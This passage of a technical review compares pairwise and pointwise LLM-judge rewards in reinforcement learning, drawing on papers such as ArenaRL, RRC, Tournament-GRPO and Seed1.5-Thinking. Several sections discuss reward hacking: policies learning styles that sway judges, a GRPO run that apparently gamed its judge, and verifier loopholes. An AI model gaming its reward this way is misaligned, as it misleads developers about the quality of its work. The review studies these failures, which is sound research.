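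The seeded bracket also used more judge calls, 60 for a group of 16 answers compared with 16 for pointwise scoring, and no pointwise run averaged repeated scores to make up the difference. The bracket's average win rate on travel tasks rose with group size, from 20.8% with two answers per group to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. With two answers, the bracket takes only four calls, and the policy still scored above pointwise GRPO's 16.4%, but on 250 test queries a gap of 4.4 points could be chance.

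With a group of two, Zhang and colleagues' method gives one answer +1 and the other −1, which is close to an earlier and simpler use of comparisons. They report that *Writing-Zero* (2025) improved open-ended writing by comparing each answer with a randomly chosen reference and giving it a positive or negative advantage depending on the verdict. They consider this approach too coarse for agents.

With eight answers per group, they compared five ways of arranging the matches on the travel tasks.

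| Arrangement | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 24 by their formula, 12 by the format | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded bracket | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

All five pairwise methods, including the pivot method with its seven comparisons, beat the pointwise runs. The seeded bracket and all pairs are too close to tell apart with 250 queries. Much of both averages comes from one of the five subtasks, searching for nearby places, where the seeded bracket won 69.9% of the time and all pairs won 66.3%. That subtask has only 50 test queries.

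The writing tasks give the fairest comparison in *ArenaRL*, because they involve no tools and the evaluation scores each text individually. The bracket beat GRPO by 6.7 points on these tasks overall, but on one set of open-ended questions both scored 79.1 and GSPO scored 80.1.

### Evaluators that resemble the reward

A policy trained on comparisons may learn whatever wins them, including a style that appeals to a judge reading two answers side by side. An evaluation that also compares answers would then overstate the policy's quality. Readers can check for this in *RRC*, which evaluates the same policies with comparisons, single scores and maths problems that don't need a judge. The table shows the lead of policies trained with win counts over those trained with scalar rewards, calculated from Wang, Zhu and colleagues' results.

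| Policy and reward model | AlpacaEval 2 (comparison) | WildBench (single scores) | MATH-500 (known answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with reasoning, 3B | +5.9 | +6.9 | +3.0 |
| Llama without reasoning, 3B | +5.5 | +6.7 | +1.6 |
| Llama with reasoning, 8B | +5.5 | +6.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama without reasoning, 8B | +4.5 | +6.1 | +4.6 |
| Qwen with reasoning, 3B | +5.4 | +4.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 3B | +8.0 | +2.6 | +1.0 |

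For the Llama policies, the lead is at least as large when the evaluator scores answers alone, so a pairwise evaluator's preferences can't fully explain it. The two Qwen rows show the opposite pattern. On MATH-500 the lead is smaller, and some of the six gaps could be chance, but all of them favour win counts. The MATH-500 results are the best evidence in *RRC* of an improvement that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. However, they compare a judge that reasons over pairs with a scalar model that doesn't reason, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from using pairs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also examined a pointwise generative model, but they report no policy trained with it.

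The evaluator may also share the training judge's preferences because it is the same model. In *ArenaRL*, Qwen3-Max supplied the rewards and was one of the two evaluators for the travel and research tasks. The other was Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues publish only the average of the two evaluators' results, so readers can't tell whether the lead shrinks under Claude, which had no part in training. The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, but the paper doesn't break this down by how the policy was trained. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on planning queries for Amap, a Chinese map service. The main business metric rose from 69% to 80%, but there was no pointwise run for comparison.

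Yang and colleagues tested for this problem by having Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had supplied none of the rewards, evaluate the policies from step 600. It scored all four tournament policies trained with four reports per call above the all-pairs policy, although the training judge had scored one of them below it. The all-pairs policy still beat every pointwise policy, but its lead over GDPO was 2.0 points, down from 5.6 under the training judge. GRPO with item scores went from the best pointwise policy to the worst, which suggests that it had learned something the training judge rewarded and the new judge didn't. Both judges are Qwen models, so they may still share some preferences. The new judge didn't evaluate the policies from step 1,100, where GDPO caught up.

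On HealthBench-Professional, the policy trained with all-pairs grading scored only 1.1 points higher than the best pointwise policy. The policies had trained on research questions, so a smaller difference is expected on this benchmark.

### Length, style and reward hacking

AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, so longer answers alone shouldn't explain the gains in *RRC*, but it doesn't adjust for headings, bullet points or a confident tone. *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* give no length-adjusted scores. Both deal with long texts, which leave a policy plenty of room to add material. The flip rates described earlier also suggest that pairwise judges are easier to sway with style than pointwise judges.

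Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the work. To find out which protocol is more prone to it, researchers would have to plot the judge's reward over the course of each run beside a measure of quality that the judge doesn't influence. Hacking would appear as a rising reward and a flat or falling measure. For win counts, the average within a group never changes, so researchers would have to plot something like the share of wins against fixed anchors instead. *RRC*, *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* don't include such a comparison.

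Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose their final policies in a way that could hide reward hacking. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one with the best win rate against GPT-4o's answers on 500 validation prompts. If a policy started exploiting its reward model late in training, this selection would discard the damaged checkpoints. Discarding them is sensible for a developer, but it removes the evidence of which reward breaks down first.

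One run in *Tournament-GRPO* looks like reward hacking. With a single overall score as the reward, the GRPO policy improved from 32.1 to 38.6 by step 600, then fell back to 32.1 by step 1,100. Over the same period, the policy trained on all pairs improved from 46.3 to 50.6. Without the reward curve, we can't tell whether the judge's scores kept rising while the reports got worse or whether training became unstable. GDPO improved over the same steps, so pointwise rewards don't always lead to this decline.

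In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim about reward hacking, but they support it mostly with pictures. They trained a model that generates driving videos, using rewards from graders that judge how realistic the vehicles look. The pairwise and pointwise graders used the same frozen image model and learned from the same kind of image pairs. On test pairs, the pairwise grader picked the better image 95% of the time and the pointwise grader 91%. The video model was then trained for 200 steps on five unusual scenes, such as a car rolling over. The published images show cleaner vehicles with pairwise rewards and occasional artefacts with pointwise ones.

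The pointwise grader squeezed each score into the range from 0 to 1, which pointwise grading doesn't require, and then applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between two scores. The difference could be at most 1, so the grader's confidence in a preference could never exceed $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The training loss kept pushing scores towards the two ends of the range, even for pairs the grader already ranked correctly. A scalar reward model without that limit might have given a better reward. Neither grader was a language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges that read and write text.

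## What published training pipelines use and why

The training experiments don't settle which protocol is better, but technical reports describe which one developers chose and sometimes why. These reports are a selected sample, because developers mostly publish the design they kept and seldom describe those that failed. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *QUEST* that many of the best research agents depend on proprietary training pipelines that outsiders can't inspect. We therefore can't learn much about which protocol works better by counting how many pipelines use each. The reasons developers give are more useful, especially when the developers also describe an attempt that failed.

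### Comparing attempts that both pass the tests

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a pairwise judge to programming tasks, which already have an automatic check. The policy, a software agent, also acts as the judge. It reads the records of two attempts at the same task that both produced a patch passing all the tests. It decides which attempt shows better debugging and editing, and in particular which would improve future accuracy more if training reinforced it.

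The judge probably compares attempts here because both patches have passed the tests and earned the same reward, so it only has to rank them and doesn't need an absolute scale. Its mistakes also do less harm than usual. A confident tone might sway the judge, but a broken patch can't beat a working one as long as the tests catch the fault.

A policy that judges itself may become a worse judge as it trains. Every ten steps, the developers compared the policy's verdicts on 200 pairs with those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, while guessing between two equally common verdicts would give 0.5. This agreement is modest, but two successful attempts can be hard to separate, and Kimi's verdicts may be wrong. Agreement fell somewhat toward the end of training, though the policy kept improving on its target tasks. Training the judge on tasks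 with known answers at the same time might keep its verdicts steadier.

### Three rewards for one research agent

Xie and colleagues trained open models to search the web and write reports with citations. For open-ended questions, they tried pointwise scores, then pairwise verdicts, and finally pairwise scores.

In the pointwise version, the judge read one report and marked each rubric item as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). In roughly half of all cases, the overall score was about 1. Xie and colleagues suspect that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare the report with. How much this would hurt training depends on where the top scores fell. If they were spread evenly across questions, most groups of eight would still contain some lower scores, although the best reports would all tie. If they were concentrated on the easier questions, up to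 half of the questions would give no signal. Which of these happened can't be determined from the published figure.

For the pairwise verdicts, a stronger teacher model wrote a report on each question. The policy's report earned 1 for beating the teacher's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training the policy lost nearly every time, so nearly every reward was 0. A fixed anchor that the policy always beats causes the same problem, because every reward is then 1.

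The design they kept also uses a report from a stronger model as a reference, but the judge no longer picks a winner. It reads both reports together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every rubric item. The system combines the item scores, using weights, into $J(r_{\text{cand}})$ for the policy's report and $J(r_{\text{ref}})$ for the reference, and then computes

$$\text{Score} = \frac{J(r_{\text{cand}})}{J(r_{\text{cand}}) + J(r_{\text{ref}})}.$$

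A score of 0.5 means the policy's report is as good as the reference. Before training, the system converts the score into one of five rewards. The table shows what happens to reports of different quality if the reference gets an 8.

| Policy's report | Score | Reward for a win, tie or loss | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.515 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 0.484 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.5 |
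| 6 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 0 | 0 |

The final reward avoids the collapse towards zero because a report that loses narrowly earns more than one that loses badly. A report earns full reward if it matches the reference's score, three-quarters if it reaches about 90% of that score, and nothing if it falls below about 74%. The reward avoids the pile-up at 1 because a generous score for the report can be offset by a generous score for the reference. If the judge raises both scores by a fifth, their ratio stays the same. Adding a point to both changes the ratio slightly, which can change the reward. For example, a report that scores 6.5 against the reference's 8 earns 0.25, while one that scores 7.5 against 9 earns 0.5.

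### What the final design leaves open

Xie and colleagues added a reference in the final version and also replaced the pointwise version's three levels per item with a scale from 0 to 10. The finer scale could account for some of the improvement, but they don't test it without the reference. They report how the abandoned rewards were distributed, but not how well policies trained on them performed.

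The five reward levels bring back some ties. Xie and colleagues introduced them to reduce the effect of small fluctuations in the score. This works when two reports fall on the same level, but two reports on either side of a boundary get rewards a quarter of a point apart, however small the real difference. All reports that match or beat the reference get the same reward, so this part of the reward will stop reflecting improvements if the policy overtakes the reference.

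A separate check of the citations can still tell such reports apart. Let $s$ be the reward from the table and $f$ the share of a report's checked citations that support the claims attached to them. The total reward is

$$R = 0.75\,s + 0.25\,s f.$$

Multiplying by $s$ prevents a report that failed the task from earning a high reward for good citations. When all eight reports match the reference, $s$ is 1 for all of them, so their rewards differ only in citation quality. GRPO then weights even small differences as heavily as large ones.

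The fixed boundaries also make the order of the two reports more important. An equal bonus for every report in a group normally does little harm to the advantages. With fixed boundaries, though, a half-point bonus for the slot that holds the policy's report would raise a score of 7.5 to 8 and the reward from 0.75 to 1, the same reward as for a report that matched the reference without the bonus. Xie and colleagues don't describe swapping the reports. Their judge was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and Jayarao and colleagues found that a model of that family and size, judging without reasoning, changed 17% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

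The choice of judge also mattered somewhat. When Xie and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-OSS-20B on 45 questions with three reports each, the two judges ranked 113 of the 135 pairs the same way. They disagreed mostly on pairs with close scores. Such pairs are probably more common in a training group, where all the reports come from one policy.

They also had trouble with close reports in another experiment. Direct preference optimization trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward during training. They built such pairs from the rubric scores, but training was unstable and the reports didn't improve. They suggest that a small difference in rubric scores often doesn't reflect a real difference in quality between two long reports, since each can be better in some respects.

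### Pointwise rubrics with something to check

The same agent receives pointwise rewards on questions with checkable answers. For one question, the agent has to identify the two listeria outbreaks that caused deaths in the United States in 2024 and give the company involved and the number of deaths for each. A program checks the response against a tree of yes-or-no criteria and returns a score between 0 and 1. Annotators agreed with 108 of 110 judgments by such programs, and in the other two the program had accepted a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues gave up pointwise grading only for questions where the judge has to assess qualities such as insight and readability.

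*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the same three levels of credit (0, 0.5 and 1) that failed in the research agent, but each criterion comes with either a known answer or a scoring tool. If there is a known answer, the judge compares the response with it and gives a short reason for the credit. If there is a tool, the judge only extracts the relevant value from the response, and the tool scores it. A judge that checks a stated date or quantity against the right one has less room to be generous than one that decides whether a report is insightful. This is probably why three levels can suffice here, although neither project tests that explanation.

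A reference answer can also help before grading, when the rubric is written. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the rubric from the question and an ideal answer, and labels each item as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. Its prompt includes a warning that the ideal answer may not be exhaustive. For the bus briefings, a pitfall item about cold weather could put C, which makes a false claim, below B, which only leaves out the chargers.

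Pitfalls can carry negative points, as in *MetaRubric* (2026). A grading prompt in that paper instructs the judge to decide whether the response meets each criterion and to cite specific evidence. It also tells the judge to require correct substance and to disregard tone and headings, two of the distractor features described earlier. Telling the judge to disregard them may not be enough. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, instructing a judge to ignore the order of the score descriptions had almost no effect.

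*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general reason for using pointwise rubrics, which is that pointwise labels contain more information than pairwise ones. Developers can work out which of two responses scores higher from the criteria each one meets, but they can't work out which criteria were met from the judge's preference alone. They can also use pointwise labels to find where the judge goes wrong.

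This is true when the judge returns only a verdict, but a pairwise judge can also return scores. The research agent's judge reads two reports together and scores each one on every criterion. Scores given separately may also imply a different preference from the one the judge would express when comparing, as Bansal and colleagues found.

### Using comparisons to write the criteria

A fixed rubric stops separating answers once the policy meets most of its items. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compares pairs of responses during training to find errors or good qualities that the rubric doesn't cover, and the system adds criteria for them. Comparing pairs shows how the current answers differ, which pointwise grading doesn't do because it scores each answer separately. Policies trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher than policies trained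 only on rubrics written by people, on benchmarks that include AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and the science test GPQA.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) also derives criteria from differences, here as part of a pairwise judgment. The judge first lists requirements for safety, instruction-following and accuracy that neither answer may violate. It then describes how the two answers differ, marks how important each difference is and turns the differences into criteria. The judge is prompted to word each criterion as a standard that doesn't depend on the two answers.

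If criteria are written from the differences between two answers, and the main difference is that one sounds more confident, confidence may become a criterion and the policy would then earn reward for it directly. Listing the strict requirements first and ranking the differences by importance should reduce this risk. Jeong and colleagues found that a judge was much more accurate on misleading pairs when it wrote criteria before comparing, but it based those criteria on the instruction, not the answers.

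### Ranking the whole group in one call

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, argue against both pointwise and pairwise grading. They say pointwise grading is efficient and gives widely spread rewards, but ignores relative differences between answers, so the judge learns a shallow version of people's preferences. They consider pairwise grading closer to how people judge, but ranking ten answers can take 45 comparisons, each with its own long reasoning. They also object that ordinary preference data records which answer won but not why, so a judge may learn to reward length when the annotators cared about accuracy.

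GRPO rescales rewards, so a wide spread is no advantage in itself. On Yu and colleagues' benchmark, rewards from a Skywork scalar model had a variance of 123, compared with 3 for FsfairX, another scalar model. But FsfairX was more accurate, at 71.4% against 63.0%.

Their alternative is a judge that reads a principle, the prompt and all the answers in one call. It reasons about the answers, scores each from 1 to 5 and ranks them. One principle they tested puts correctness first, then detail and then formatting, and adds that a short correct answer always beats a long wrong one. In the model of the shifting standard, a single call shifts every score in the group by the same amount, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the mean. The method would therefore get the main benefit of comparison with one judge call per group.

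To train the judge, Yu and colleagues had four large models score and rank lists of answers under 150 principles, and kept the rankings most of them agreed on. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to reproduce these rankings, with a larger penalty for reversing two answers that were far apart. On new principles, the judge ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, up from 71.3% before training. Accuracy fell to 67.4% when they removed the principles and to 73.2% when they split the training lists into pairs. The drop from using pairs favours ranking whole groups, but the test also used ranked lists, which gave a judge trained on lists an advantage.

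The wording of the principle matters too. When the wrong answer was longer and better formatted, a judge told to consider only accuracy chose correctly 82.5% of the time. Listing accuracy and detail as goals could give worse results than asking for "good" responses, because the judge had to decide which goal came first.

Yu and colleagues also used the judge to train a policy. They wrote one principle about refusing harmful requests gently without refusing harmless ones, and trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with the judge as the only source of reward. They trained a second policy in the same setup with rewards from the Skywork model. The policy trained on the principle refused slightly fewer harmless requests and more often offered an alternative when it refused a harmful one. GPT-4.1 also preferred its writing on MT-Bench.

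This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking a group together. The judge also reasoned before scoring and had a description of the behaviour the developers wanted, while the Skywork model had learned from a fixed set of preferences. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four models that produced the judge's training data, so the policy may have learned to write responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly.

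The method also has limits. With only five possible scores, some of eight answers must tie, while a full ranking separates even equally good answers. Tripathi and colleagues found, using lists of three, that how two answers compare can depend on what else is in the list. Their software hides the names of the answers and shuffles them, so a judge's preference for a certain position becomes random noise but isn't removed. Length may be the biggest obstacle, because Yu and colleagues trained the judge on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and even one research report could exceed that.

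### Training on judged and checked tasks together

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on a reasoning model, also describes different protocols for different tasks. For science and maths problems, grading is pointwise with a reference: a verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. For creative writing, translation and role-playing, a generative reward model trained on human preferences compares two responses, and the reward is the probability it gives to one of them being better. The report doesn't specify where the second response comes from or the order in which the judge reads them.

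One of ByteDance's two reasons for comparing responses is that a direct comparison keeps the judge from concentrating on irrelevant details. In the experiments on distractor features, comparison had the opposite effect on several judges, though mostly on ones that hadn't been trained on preferences. ByteDance gives no figures for its own judge.

The other reason is that training on a mix of judged and verifier-checked tasks became more stable. The developers suggest that ordinary reward models sometimes produce extreme scores, which don't combine well with a verifier's yes-or-no results. If a correct proof earns 1 and a good poem earns 6, the poem can dominate the update. A probability can't exceed 1, but a developer could also squeeze a pointwise score into the same range. ByteDance used a form of PPO. With GRPO, which rescales rewards separately for each prompt, extreme scores on one type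 of task should cause less trouble.

The developers discuss reward hacking only for the pointwise verifier. They warn that a policy can exploit loopholes in a verifier that answers without reasoning, and they trained a second one that reasons first. On 456 cases chosen because the simpler verifier handled them unreliably, it was 82.7% accurate and the reasoning verifier was 99.3% accurate. That selection makes the simpler verifier look worse than usual, since it was over 98% accurate on the training examples.

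### When each protocol fits

The table lists the main choices, newest first, and separates the reasons developers stated from those that seem likely from the design.

| Pipeline | Tasks | Protocol | Compared or checked against | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* | Programming tasks solved twice | Pairwise verdict | Another passing attempt | Inferred: tests can't rank two passing attempts |
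| Xie and colleagues | Open-ended reports | Pairwise scores | A stronger model's report | Stated: pointwise scores piled up at the top, verdicts at the bottom |
| Xie and colleagues | Fact-finding | Pointwise rubric | Criteria that a program checks | Inferred: the criteria can be checked |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* | Tasks with item-level references | Pointwise rubric | Known answers or scoring tools | Inferred: each item has its own standard |
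| Yu and colleagues | Safety and helpfulness | Whole group in one call | The rest of the group | Stated: relative judgments at low cost |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Writing, translation, role-play | Pairwise probability | Another response | Stated: stability alongside checked tasks |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Maths and science | Pointwise yes or no | Reference answer | Stated: recognises equivalent answers in different forms |

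The clearest reason to grade answers one at a time is that a reference answer or a list of checkable criteria is available. ByteDance and Xie et al. both switch between pointwise and pairwise grading within a single training run, depending on whether the judge has one. Without one, the judge has to supply its own standard, and a second answer gives it something to compare against.

Some decisions need an absolute threshold, which win counts within a group can't provide. Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their agent only on sample reports that scored at least 0.475, which means they were about 90% as good as the reference. A fixed threshold works with these pairwise scores because the reference for each question stays the same. The software agent gets its threshold from the tests.

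Judging takes more time and compute as groups grow and answers get longer, which favours comparing each answer with one reference over comparing all pairs. Xie and colleagues ran their rubric evaluations in the background while training continued, because the evaluations took about four minutes on average and up to half an hour. Yu and colleagues reduce the time and compute further by grading the whole group at once, but this only works if the judge can read all the answers together.

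Pairwise comparison is most useful when two answers would get the same absolute score but still differ in a way the judge can detect, as two patches that both pass the tests might. When the answers barely differ, neither pairwise nor pointwise grading gives much signal. To avoid this, ByteDance sampled several responses per prompt before training, scored them with a reward model and dropped the prompts whose scores hardly varied.

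A fixed reference has to suit the policy's current level. The teacher's reports were too strong for verdicts at the start of training, but scoring by margin made the same kind of reference usable. Xie and colleagues also removed 271 of 2,498 open-ended questions because their reference reports scored badly, and a weak reference would have made full reward too easy to earn. Once the policy overtakes the reference, the developer has to find a stronger reference or compare the policy's answers with each other.
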